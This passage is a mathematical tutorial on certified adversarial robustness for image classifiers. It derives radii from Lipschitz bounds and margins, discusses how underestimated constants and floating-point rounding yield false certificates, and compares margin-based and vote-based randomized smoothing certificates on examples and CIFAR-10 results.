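$$r = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

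The margin is easy to compute, but a good value for $L$ is harder to find. A bound far above the true Lipschitz constant makes the radius needlessly small, and a value below it can make the certificate false.

### Why the label cannot change within the radius

Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score of class $j$ by $a_j$. The Lipschitz condition limits all these changes together: $\sum_j a_j^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|^2$. The lead of the right class $y$ over class $j$ changes by $a_y - a_j$, and

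$$(a_y - a_j)^2 = 2(a_y^2 + a_j^2) - (a_y + a_j)^2 \le 2L^2\|\delta\|^2.$$

No lead can therefore shrink by more than $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. The margin is the smallest of the leads, so it obeys the same limit:

$$m(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The right side is positive when $\|\delta\| < r$, so the label stays the same. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this form of the result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

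The ramp loss gives the same radius for margins up to $\gamma$, but larger margins don't increase it further. The loss rises by at most $\sqrt2\,L/\gamma$ per unit of distance, so it stays below 1 within a distance of $\min(m(x), \gamma)/(\sqrt2\,L)$.

In the toy case the scores are $x/2$ and $-x/2$, so $L = 1/\sqrt2$ and the radius at $x = 1$ is 1, the true distance to the boundary. Because the label changes at exactly that distance, $m(x)$ and $L$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The radius is exact only if the two leading scores change at equal and opposite rates and the margin falls at the greatest allowed rate all the way to the boundary. If the toy scores were $x$ and 0, the margin and the boundary would not change, but $L$ would be 1 and the radius only 0.71.

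Bounding each score difference separately removes this loss. If the last layer is linear with one row of weights $w_j$ per class, and $L'$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before it, then $f_y - f_j$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L'\|w_y - w_j\|$. The radius becomes

$$r = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{L'\,\|w_y - w_j\|},$$

which is 1 again for the scores $x$ and 0. It is never smaller than the radius from the general formula with $L = L'\|W\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch a vector. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks whose score difference is itself the signed distance to the boundary. For those networks the certificate is exact.

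### Other ways of measuring distance

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves the certificate for every $\ell_p$ norm, $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The factor $\sqrt2$ becomes $2^{1-1/p}$, provided $L$ is a bound in the same norm. The factor is 1 for $p = 1$, because the absolute changes in the scores sum to at most $L\|\delta\|$. It is 2 for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures only the largest change in any coordinate, so the correct class's score can fall by $L\|\delta\|$ while another class's score rises by the same amount.

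For $\ell_\infty$, the larger factor is less of a problem than the small margins that the Lipschitz constraint can force. Suppose images have $d$ pixels, each 0 or 1, and the task is to decide whether any pixel is on. Two different images are always 1 apart in this norm, so a classifier with a certified radius of 1/2 exists. But suppose the classifier is a network with one linear layer and two scores. To make it 1-Lipschitz, the absolute weights in each row must sum to at most 1, so some pixel has a combined absolute weight of at most $2/d$ across the two rows. Switching on that pixel in a blank image changes the lead by at most $2/d$, yet the label has to change, so one of the two images has a margin of at most $1/d$ and a radius of at most $1/(2d)$.

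*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same limit holds at any depth for networks of constrained linear layers and element-wise activations. With 784 pixels, the limit is 0.0006, which is less than one step on a 256-level brightness scale. Networks that also sort values or take maxima can avoid this limit. The rest of this section uses Euclidean distance, for which layer-by-layer constraints work much better.

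### Why a large margin is not enough

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. The other network is 1-Lipschitz and has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24. The ordinary network's margin is 30 times larger, but its boundary is less than a third as far from the image.

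The ResNet's margin falls by about 146 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin cannot fall faster than $\sqrt2$ per unit in any direction. Its margins can still be close to 0, which makes the guaranteed radius too small to be useful, so designers train these networks with losses that enlarge the margin.

### Bounding L layer by layer

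A feed-forward network applies its layers in sequence, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on $L$. A linear layer's constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU layer's constant is at most 1, and bias terms don't affect a layer's constant. For two branches with constants $L_1$ and $L_2$, Tsuzuku and colleagues use $L_1 + L_2$ if the network adds the branches' outputs and $\sqrt{L_1^2 + L_2^2}$ if it concatenates them.

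The product can be far too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. For example, take

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but applying both returns the original vector, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound exceeds a million and the true constant is still 1.

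Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness on a small image classifier. With ordinary training, the product was about 40 times the largest slope they found, and the median certified radius was 0.012. An attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97, about 80 times the certified radius. After training that penalised a large $L$ and small margins, the product was only 1.4 times the largest slope found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, where the product bound was of the order of ten million for an ordinary network and 15.8 for one trained for certification. The true constant of the second network was at least 11.0.

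Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of points at radius $\epsilon$, there is a classifier whose global constant certifies the same points at that radius. Points in the set with different labels must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart. The new classifier gives every location the label of its nearest point in the set, and its score is the signed distance to the resulting boundary. This score has slope 1 everywhere, and each point lies more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary, so the global constant certifies all of them. The theorem shows only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it.

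### Building layers with a known constant

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound is 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the network's output then often changes much less than the bound allows. For example, if each layer halves the difference between two inputs, ten layers shrink it by a factor of 1,024. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation and avoid it with orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $Q^\top Q = I$ and preserve the length of every vector. ReLU units also cause some attenuation, because they replace negative values with 0. Leino and colleagues got better results with an activation that sorts values in pairs, which also preserves length.

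Brau and colleagues work through one way to construct an orthogonal layer. Training adjusts an unrestricted square matrix $\theta$, and the layer uses

$$Q = \exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^3}{6} + \cdots, \qquad A = \theta - \theta^\top.$$

Transposing $A$ reverses its sign, so $Q^\top = \exp(-A) = Q^{-1}$ and $Q^\top Q = I$. In the two-dimensional case, let $\theta$ have $t$ in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere. Then

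$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & t \\ -t & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t & \sin t \\ -\sin t & \cos t \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a rotation, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for any value of $t$. After training, the designer can compute $Q$ once and store it.

For convolutional layers, a version called SOC sums only the first terms of the series, so the result is not exactly orthogonal. In the example with $t = 1$, stopping after $A^2/2$ gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.118. Ten such layers would have a Lipschitz constant of 3.05, so a certificate computed with a constant of 1 would overstate the radius threefold. A sound certificate has to include a bound on the error from the missing terms.

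Li and colleagues build orthogonal convolutions from projections instead. In the simplest case, each output position adds the component of one input position along certain directions to the remaining component of its neighbour. These components are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total length stays the same.

Attention layers, the core of language models, do not fit this scheme. They multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so their slope has no upper limit. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

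### False certificates from an underestimated L

The usual way to compute a spectral norm is power iteration, which starts from a random vector $v$, repeatedly replaces it with $M^\top M v$, and estimates the norm as $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$. By definition this ratio cannot exceed the norm, so the estimate approaches it from below. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the result an upper-bound estimate, which is wrong for any finite number of steps. The review does warn that CLEVER, another popular estimate that extrapolates from sampled slopes, gives no formal certificate.

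Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix $M$ itself with $M^\top M$, which squares the spectral norm. After $n$ steps it takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm, and then takes the $2^n$-th root. For a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the true norm is 2. Starting power iteration from the vector $(0.1, 1)$ gives:

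| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.777 | 2.001 |

After two steps, power iteration would make the certified radius about 13% too large, while Gram iteration would make it 0.05% too small. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term to the power iteration estimate, which makes it an upper bound with a known probability. A single random start gives only about 20% confidence, but taking the largest bound from 128 starts reduces the chance of failure below $10^{-12}$.

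Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a more serious error in the code that Leino and colleagues had released. To avoid dividing by zero, that code added $10^{-9}$ to the length of the vector at each step of power iteration. When the weights are very small, the added number is larger than the length, and the estimate of $L$ becomes far too small. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on MNIST handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which left the network's scores unchanged. But the code now reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

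The code also certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input has margin 0 and lies on the decision boundary. For some networks with extremely small weights, rounding made the computed $L$ exactly 0, so the code certified every input.

Their own certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and it comes with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. On an MNIST network trained for certification, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified code. Attacks failed on 97.46%, so the true share of stable predictions lies between 95.74% and 97.46%. Computing $L$ took 17 minutes, and each image then took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which limits accuracy on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was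 35.95% at radius 0.141, while the best unverified result at that radius was 78.1%.

The proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, but deployed networks round. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a deployed network has no finite Lipschitz constant. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates caused by rounding. For normally trained networks, he found them only at radii of about two millionths or less. He then added huge bias terms to the MNIST network that cancel in exact arithmetic but magnify the rounding errors. The network remained 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but at least 24 of them had an image within that radius that the network labelled differently. For a CIFAR-10 network with the same modification,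 at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. Murray's remedy is to keep $L$ but require a margin large enough to also cover the greatest rounding error possible anywhere in the ball.

### From pixel margins to a count of errors

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example marking which parts of an endoscopy image show a polyp. The false negative rate, the share of true polyp pixels the network misses, is a useful performance measure here. This rate is an average 0-1 loss, but *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses margins to bound it.

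Each correctly labelled pixel $i$ has its own radius $R_i = m_i/(\sqrt2\,L)$, and a pixel that the network already gets wrong has $R_i = 0$. One could simply count the pixels with a radius of at most $\epsilon$, the length of the perturbation. But this count is too pessimistic, because a single perturbation has to flip all the pixels at once. If $L$ bounds the change in the scores of all pixels together, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves this long list of scores by at most $L\epsilon$. Flipping pixel $i$ requires a movement of at least $LR_i$ in that pixel's own scores. Different pixels have separate scores, so the squares add up, and an attacker can flip a set of pixels only if

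$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le \epsilon^2.$$

The largest possible number of errors is the number of true polyp pixels whose squared radii can be added, smallest first, without the sum exceeding $\epsilon^2$. Suppose an image has 100 polyp pixels, each with a radius of 0.1, and $\epsilon = 0.3$. Any one of the pixels could flip on its own, but at most 9 can flip together, because $9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.3^2$, so the false negative rate is at most 9%. The square root of the sum of the 50 smallest squared radii is a lower bound on the perturbation needed to miss half the polyp.

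The resulting guarantees vary widely. For one polyp image, Massena and colleagues certify that no perturbation of length 0.25 can raise the false negative rate from 1% to more than 14%. Over the whole test set, the certified upper limit on that rate is 61% at length 0.1 and 87% at length 0.3, which is too high to be reassuring in clinical use. The true worst-case rate may be lower, because the proof allows every combination of score changes of total size $L\epsilon$, including many that no perturbation of the image could produce.

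The method's main advantage is speed. On street scenes of about a million pixels, it certified 81.8% of pixels as correct at radius 0.1, in about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing of an unconstrained network certified 83.1% but took about 62 seconds. At radius 0.17, the method certified 77.3% and smoothing certified 84.8%.

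## How a margin loss keeps the radius from vanishing

With 100,000 samples, the votes cannot certify a radius above $3.81\sigma$, however far away the boundary is, so the certified radius shrinks to zero as the noise does. A Lipschitz-constrained network has a certified radius of $m(x)/(\sqrt2\,L)$ without noise, and adding a tiny amount of noise should not destroy it. A certificate built on a margin loss avoids this problem because moving the input a short distance can change the average margin loss only slightly, and the limit on that change does not depend on the noise level.

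### Moving every noisy copy by the same distance

Let $\ell$ be a loss that changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the input, and let $\bar\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\varepsilon)]$ be its average over the noise. When an adversary moves the input by $\delta$, the noisy copy $x + \varepsilon$ becomes $x + \delta + \varepsilon$. It has moved by exactly $\|\delta\|$, whatever $\varepsilon$ was, so its loss has changed by at most $K\|\delta\|$. The average obeys the same limit:

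$$|\bar\ell(x+\delta) - \bar\ell(x)| \le \mathbb{E}\big|\ell(x+\delta+\varepsilon) - \ell(x+\varepsilon)\big| \le K\|\delta\|.$$

This argument requires only that the noise have the same distribution at $x$ and at $x+\delta$. It does not depend on $\sigma$, the number of coordinates or the noise being Gaussian. A camera whose noise grows in the dark parts of an image would not meet this requirement.

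The proofs whose radius shrinks with $\sigma$ compare the two noise distributions differently. In the toy case with $\sigma = 0.01$ and a shift of 0.1, the two distributions barely overlap, and their total variation distance is 0.9999994, almost the maximum of 1. Yet no copy has moved by more than 0.1. The Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance needed to move one distribution onto the other, is exactly 0.1.

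The 0-1 loss has no finite $K$, so the argument does not work for it. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that averaging over noise gives any bounded function, however irregular, a finite slope. But for the 0-1 loss, the bound from the greatest-slope proof is $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, which is about 40 at $\sigma = 0.01$.

The bound on second derivatives grows even faster as the noise level $\sigma$ shrinks. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a loss between 0 and $M$, the gradient of the average loss under noise changes by at most $2M/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. With $M = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, that limit is 20,000.

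Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, put both facts into one bound. For a function with values between 0 and 1, the average has a slope of at most

$$\min\left\{K,\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\right\}.$$

Averaging over noise therefore never raises a Lipschitz constant. When the noise is small, $K$ is the smaller of the two numbers and the only one that stays useful.

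Near the boundary of the toy case, with $\sigma = 0.01$, moving the input from 0.01 to −0.01 raises the average 0-1 loss from 0.16 to 0.84. The same move raises the average ramp loss with $\gamma = 1$ only from 0.989 to 0.999.

### A certificate for the vote classifier

The vote classifier ignores by how much each noisy copy wins, but a proof about it is free to use that information. The ramp loss of width $\gamma$ changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L/\gamma$ per unit of distance, and it is never below the 0-1 loss. So if $p(x+\delta)$ is the right label's vote share after the perturbation,

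$$1 - p(x+\delta) \;\le\; \bar\ell_\gamma(x+\delta) \;\le\; \bar\ell_\gamma(x) + \frac{\sqrt2\,L}{\gamma}\,\|\delta\|.$$

The right label keeps its majority as long as the last expression is below 1/2. Solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the certified radius

$$r = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,L}\left(\frac12 - \bar\ell_\gamma(x)\right).$$

The designer can choose $\gamma$. As $\sigma$ tends to 0, the average ramp loss tends to the ramp loss at $x$ itself, which makes the trade-off simple. In the toy case $m(x) = 1$ and $\sqrt2\,L = 1$. A ramp of width 0.5 has loss 0 at the test point but a slope of 2, so the radius is 0.25. A ramp of width 1.5 has a gentler slope of 2/3 but starts with a loss of 1/3, and the radius is again 0.25. The best width is 1, the margin itself, which gives 0.5. In general the best $\gamma$ is $m(x)$ and the radius tends to

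$$\frac{m(x)}{2\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With more noise, the best width is the median margin of the noisy copies. Multiplying the radius by $\sqrt2\,L$ gives $\gamma/2 - \gamma\,\bar\ell_\gamma(x)$. Widening the ramp by a small amount $h$ adds $h/2$ to the first term and subtracts $h$ times the share of copies with a margin below $\gamma$, so the radius increases only while that share is less than half. A designer who estimates the median from samples needs a fresh batch to estimate the average ramp loss, because reusing the samples that set $\gamma$ would bias the estimate.

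### Where the other half goes

The ramp certificate no longer vanishes, but it tends to only half the noise-free radius. This reduction comes from the step that replaces the 0-1 loss with the ramp loss.

Suppose the noise in the toy case is negligible, and an adversary moves the input from 1 to 0.5. Every noisy copy now has a margin of about 0.5 and a ramp loss of about 0.5. All the votes are still right, but the proof has to stop because the average ramp loss has reached 1/2. The average would also be 1/2 if half of the copies had wrong votes and a ramp loss of 1 while the other half had a ramp loss of 0, and then the vote would be tied. This cannot happen with little noise and a known $L$, because copies that lie close together have nearly equal margins, but the inequality between the two losses does not use that fact.

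Voting itself is not to blame, and a slightly different proof recovers the missing half. Suppose more than half of the noisy copies at $x$ have a margin above some number $t$. The perturbation lowers each copy's margin by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$, so if $\|\delta\| \le t/(\sqrt2\,L)$, all of these copies still have a positive margin and the right label still has a majority. The certified radius is therefore

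$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

and $t$ can be any number below the median margin. As $\sigma$ tends to 0, the median tends to $m(x)$ and the vote classifier gets the whole noise-free radius. This proof applies the transport argument to each copy separately and averages nothing. The ramp loss is still useful where the quantity of interest is an average loss rather than a majority.

### A certificate for the averaged-score classifier

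The averaged-score classifier allows a more direct argument. Let $\bar m(x) = \mathbb{E}[m(x+\varepsilon)]$ be the averaged margin. On every noisy copy, the right class leads each rival by at least the margin, so its average score leads each rival's average score by at least $\bar m(x)$. The prediction is right whenever $\bar m(x)$ is positive. Since the margin has a slope of at most $\sqrt2\,L$, the transport argument gives

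$$\bar m(x+\delta) \ge \bar m(x) - \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\bar m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

As $\sigma$ tends to 0, $\bar m(x)$ tends to $m(x)$, so the radius tends to $m(x)/(\sqrt2\,L)$. The proof does not lose a half, because a positive average margin is enough for a correct prediction and no vote is needed.

Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, gives a closely related radius whose numerator is the margin of the averaged scores, which can be larger than the averaged margin. Suppose the right class always scores 1, while class A scores 0.8 on half of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, and class B does the reverse. The margin is 0.2 on every copy, and so on average. But A and B both average 0.4, so the margin of the averaged scores is 0.6 and the radius is three times as large. For estimation, Liang still records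 one number per copy, the top score minus the best rival's, because a single average is easier to bound from samples than one average per class. The two margins are equal when there are only two classes, and they converge as the noise falls for any number of classes.

How small must the noise be? The averaged margin differs from $m(x)$ by at most $\sqrt2\,L$ times the average length of the noise, so the radius is at least

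$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L} - \sigma\sqrt d.$$

For the 1-Lipschitz network that Brau and colleagues examined on a CIFAR-10 image, the noise-free radius was about 0.24. These images have 3,072 coordinates, so at $\sigma = 0.002$ the averaged-margin radius is at least 0.13. At the same noise level, votes from 100,000 samples could certify a radius of at most 0.0076. The 0.13 bound is pessimistic because it assumes the margin falls at the greatest allowed rate in whatever direction the noise points. If the scores are linear over the range of the noise and no other class overtakes the runner-up, averaging doesn't change the margin.

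### Different classifiers, different certificates

The ramp and averaged-margin certificates apply to different classifiers, so swapping them can produce a false guarantee. In the first section's example, class A leads by 0.1 on 60% of the copies and class B leads by 0.9 on the rest, so A wins the vote and B has the higher average score.

The averaged margin of B is 0.3, which certifies B for the averaged-score classifier at a radius of $0.21/L$. For the vote classifier, the best ramp for A has width 0.1 and an average loss of 0.4, which certifies A at $0.007/L$. The median argument gives a radius of up to $0.07/L$. Each certificate is valid only for its own classifier, so someone who computed the averaged margin and then deployed the vote would have a certificate for B when the system outputs A.

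When the noise is small, the conflict disappears at any input $x$ with a positive margin, because the network gives nearly all the noisy copies the same label as $x$. The conflict can remain at the noise levels commonly used for smoothing.

### The running example with 100,000 samples

So far the averages have been exact, but in practice they come from samples. Sampling made the vote's radius vanish, so the margin certificate also has to work with sampled averages.

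The tool is Gaussian concentration. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains the idea in words: if a function is stable in its input, its value at a random Gaussian input lies close to its mean. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) gives the one-sided form needed here. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ and $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables, then

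$$\Pr\big(F(g) \ge \mathbb{E}F(g) + t\big) \le e^{-t^2/2K^2}.$$

To apply this, stack the noise of all $n$ copies into one long vector. The average of the $n$ margins is a function of that vector, and its Lipschitz constant is only $\sqrt2\,L\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The factor $\sigma$ appears because smaller noise moves each margin less. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ appears because each copy contributes only $1/n$ of the average. Setting the probability equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives the amount to subtract from the observed average:

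$$t = \sqrt2\,L\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}}.$$

In the toy case, $\sqrt2\,L = 1$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the correction is 0.0012. The observed average margin will be very close to 1, so the certified radius is about 0.999. The votes of the same 100,000 copies certify a radius of 0.38.

The exact version of the inequality hardly affects the radius. *AI4SLT* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the two-sided form in Lean 4. Its version has an extra factor of 2 in front of the exponential, which *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (2024) shows to be unnecessary. With that factor, the radius would still round to 0.999.

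Here are the radii at three noise levels, with the same $n$ and $\alpha$ throughout and a true distance of 1. The calculation assumes the sample statistics take their typical values.

| Certificate | Classifier | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\sigma = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Vote | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| Average ramp loss, $\gamma = 1$ | Vote | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.496 |
| Median margin | Vote | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
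| Averaged margin | Averaged-score | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

The ramp certificate is the worst of the four at $\sigma = 0.5$, because the margins vary a lot there and many copies have a large ramp loss. Its radius overtakes that of the vote-share certificate before $\sigma$ falls to 0.1, and is 13 times as large at $\sigma = 0.01$. The toy case somewhat favors the margin certificates, since its margin falls at exactly the rate $\sqrt2\,L$ all the way to the boundary. A loose bound on a network's $L$ would shrink the numbers in the last three rows without changing the first.

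The same samples can certify a much larger radius when we record margins instead of only votes. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the votes can be unanimous even if there is a boundary at distance 0.05. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) explains that the vote certificate has to cover every classifier that responds to the noise in the same way, so it can't exclude such a boundary. A margin of about 1 on every noisy copy, together with a slope of at most 1, does exclude it.

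### What the margin certificates require

The margin certificates lack what Zargarbashi and colleagues call the black-box property of the vote certificate, because they require a valid upper bound on $L$. The averaged-margin calculation uses this bound twice, in the radius and in the sampling correction. If the bound is too low, both will be wrong in a way that overstates robustness.

For an ordinary network, the valid bounds on the slope are usually too loose to be useful. Delattre and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier, with various amounts of noise and multiplied its layer constants. The products ranged from about $10^{10}$ to $3 \times 10^{12}$. If the scores are probabilities, the margin is at most 1, so the certified radius cannot exceed about $7 \times 10^{-11}$. They also searched for the steepest slope near the test inputs and found values between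 3.8 and 235. These values would give far larger radii, but they cannot support a certificate because the search may have missed a steeper slope. For such a network, a vote with plenty of noise is the better choice.

Even with a valid $L$, the radius is small if the margin is small compared with $L$. The same 2025 paper reports products between 6 and 37 for LiResNet, a Lipschitz-constrained network. With probabilities as scores, even $L = 6$ and a perfect margin of 1 give a radius of only 0.12. Votes from 100,000 samples can certify that radius once $\sigma$ is above about 0.03, provided the network still labels nearly all of the noisy copies correctly. The margin certificate is therefore certain to have an advantage at low enough noise, but on current networks the noise may have to be quite low.

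### Does the noise add anything?

As $\sigma$ tends to 0, the averaged-margin certificate turns into the deterministic certificate $m(x)/(\sqrt2\,L)$, which needs a single run of the network and has no failure probability. If the noisy version can at best match it in this limit, the noise seems pointless.

This is right for very small noise. In the toy case, it would be silly to run the network 100,000 times at $\sigma = 0.01$ to certify a radius of 0.9999 instead of 1. A designer who has a good bound on $L$ and can leave out the noise should compute the deterministic certificate first.

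But a designer cannot always remove the noise. For example, a camera might add independent Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ to every frame, and a system might average the toy scores over 100 frames. Nobody observes the clean input, so nobody can compute its margin. The deterministic certificate for a single frame covers the network's label on that frame, not the system's output. The certificate from the averaged margin does cover the output, and its radius at $\alpha = 0.001$ is about 0.996. If the system instead took a vote and recorded only the labels, 100 unanimous frames would certify a radius of 0.015. Halving the camera's noise would halve that radius, even though the system would be more reliable. This drop comes from a limit of the analysis, and measuring performance by the margin instead of the label removes that limit.

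Averaging over moderate noise can also raise or lower the margin itself. Suppose the margin function is $0.05 + |z - x|$ near the input $x$, so $x$ is at the bottom of a narrow dip. With a slope bound of 1, the network alone has a certified radius of 0.05. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the averaged-score classifier has a margin of 0.13, so its certified radius is 0.13. If $x$ is instead at the top of a peak, with margin function $0.5 - |z - x|$, averaging lowers the radius from 0.5 to 0.42.

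Averaging also flattens the steepest parts of a bounded score function, and Delattre et al. (2023) prove bounds on the slope that use both $L$ and $\sigma$. In their analysis, the improvement over the better of the two bounds that use only $L$ or only $\sigma$ is greatest at an intermediate noise level and tends to 0 as the noise vanishes.

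## Combining the network's Lipschitz bound with the noise

For a score between 0 and $b$, the previous section's two limits on the slope of the average are $L$ and $b/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$. At moderate noise levels the network's smoothness and the averaging operate together, and Delattre and colleagues (2023) prove a limit below either one:

$$\text{slope of the averaged score} \;\le\; L\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b}{2\sqrt2\,L\,\sigma}\right).$$

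A margin certificate divides a margin by a slope, so a lower limit on the slope gives a larger radius.

### Where the bound comes from

This expression is $L$ times the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ lies within $b/(2L)$ of 0. The error function, erf, gives that probability. An example shows why it appears. Suppose a score rises from 0 to $b$ at rate $L$, along a ramp of length $b/L$, and is flat on both sides. If the input is at the middle of the ramp, the slope of the averaged score there is $L$ times the share of noisy copies that land on the ramp.

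The proof that no other score has a steeper average pairs each noise vector with its mirror image. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 and $z = u^\top\varepsilon$ the noise along it, and let $\varepsilon'$ be $\varepsilon$ with that component reversed. The two vectors are equally likely, so the averaged score $\bar s$ has slope

$$u^\top\nabla\bar s(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\,s(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[z\,\big(s(x+\varepsilon) - s(x+\varepsilon')\big)\big].$$

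The two noisy copies are $2|z|$ apart, so their scores differ by at most $2L|z|$. They also differ by at most $b$, the whole range of the score. The slope is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|z|\,\min(b,\,2L|z|)\big],$$

and working out this average gives the formula. The centred ramp reaches the limit exactly, so $b$, $L$ and $\sigma$ alone cannot justify a lower one.

With little noise, nearly all the copies land on the ramp and the bound tends to $L$. With a lot of noise, the share that lands on it is about $b/L$ times the peak density $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, so the bound tends to $b/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, which does not depend on $L$. For $b = 1$, this limit is half the slope bound in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. The greatest-slope proof for votes gives the same number without assuming that $L$ is finite, although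 Delattre and colleagues credit the halving to that assumption.

The gain over the better of the two simple limits is largest where they are equal:

$$\sigma^* = \frac{b}{L\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

At $\sigma^*$, the error function equals 0.79, so the slope bound is 21% below $L$ and the same margin certifies a radius 26.6% larger. The gain shrinks on both sides of $\sigma^*$. At half that noise level, the slope bound is only 1.2% below $L$, and at twice that level, it is 6% below the limit from noise alone.

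### The CIFAR-10 test

Delattre and colleagues tested the bound on one network with a known Lipschitz constant of 5. It is made of Sandwich layers, which build the activation into each constrained layer. They trained it with noise of $\sigma = 0.4$. To limit the range of the scores, they replaced each list of scores with the nearest list of non-negative numbers that sum to $b = 3$, which cannot raise the Lipschitz constant.

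For a whole list of scores, the bound is slightly different. Two such lists can be $\sqrt2\,b$ apart, so the factor $2\sqrt2$ in the formula becomes 2 and the best noise level becomes $b/(L\sqrt\pi)$, which is 0.34 here. At that level the limit from noise alone is also 5, while the combined bound is 3.95. With 10,000 noisy copies per image and $\alpha = 0.001$, the certified accuracies were:

| Slope bound | Radius 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 | Time per image |
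|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant, no noise | 40% | 27.18% | 13.65% | 9.15% | 0.004 s |
| Noise alone | 47.9% | 28.17% | 6.42% | 0% | 0.9 s |
| Combined | 52.56% | 39.09% | 21.9% | 13.53% | 0.9 s |

The 0% follows from the settings. No margin can exceed 3 after the projection, so the noise-only certificate's radius cannot exceed $3/(5\sqrt2) = 0.42$ for any image. The combined certificate's maximum radius is 0.54. The noise-free certificate must use the scores before projection, because a radius of 0.5 requires a margin above 3.5.

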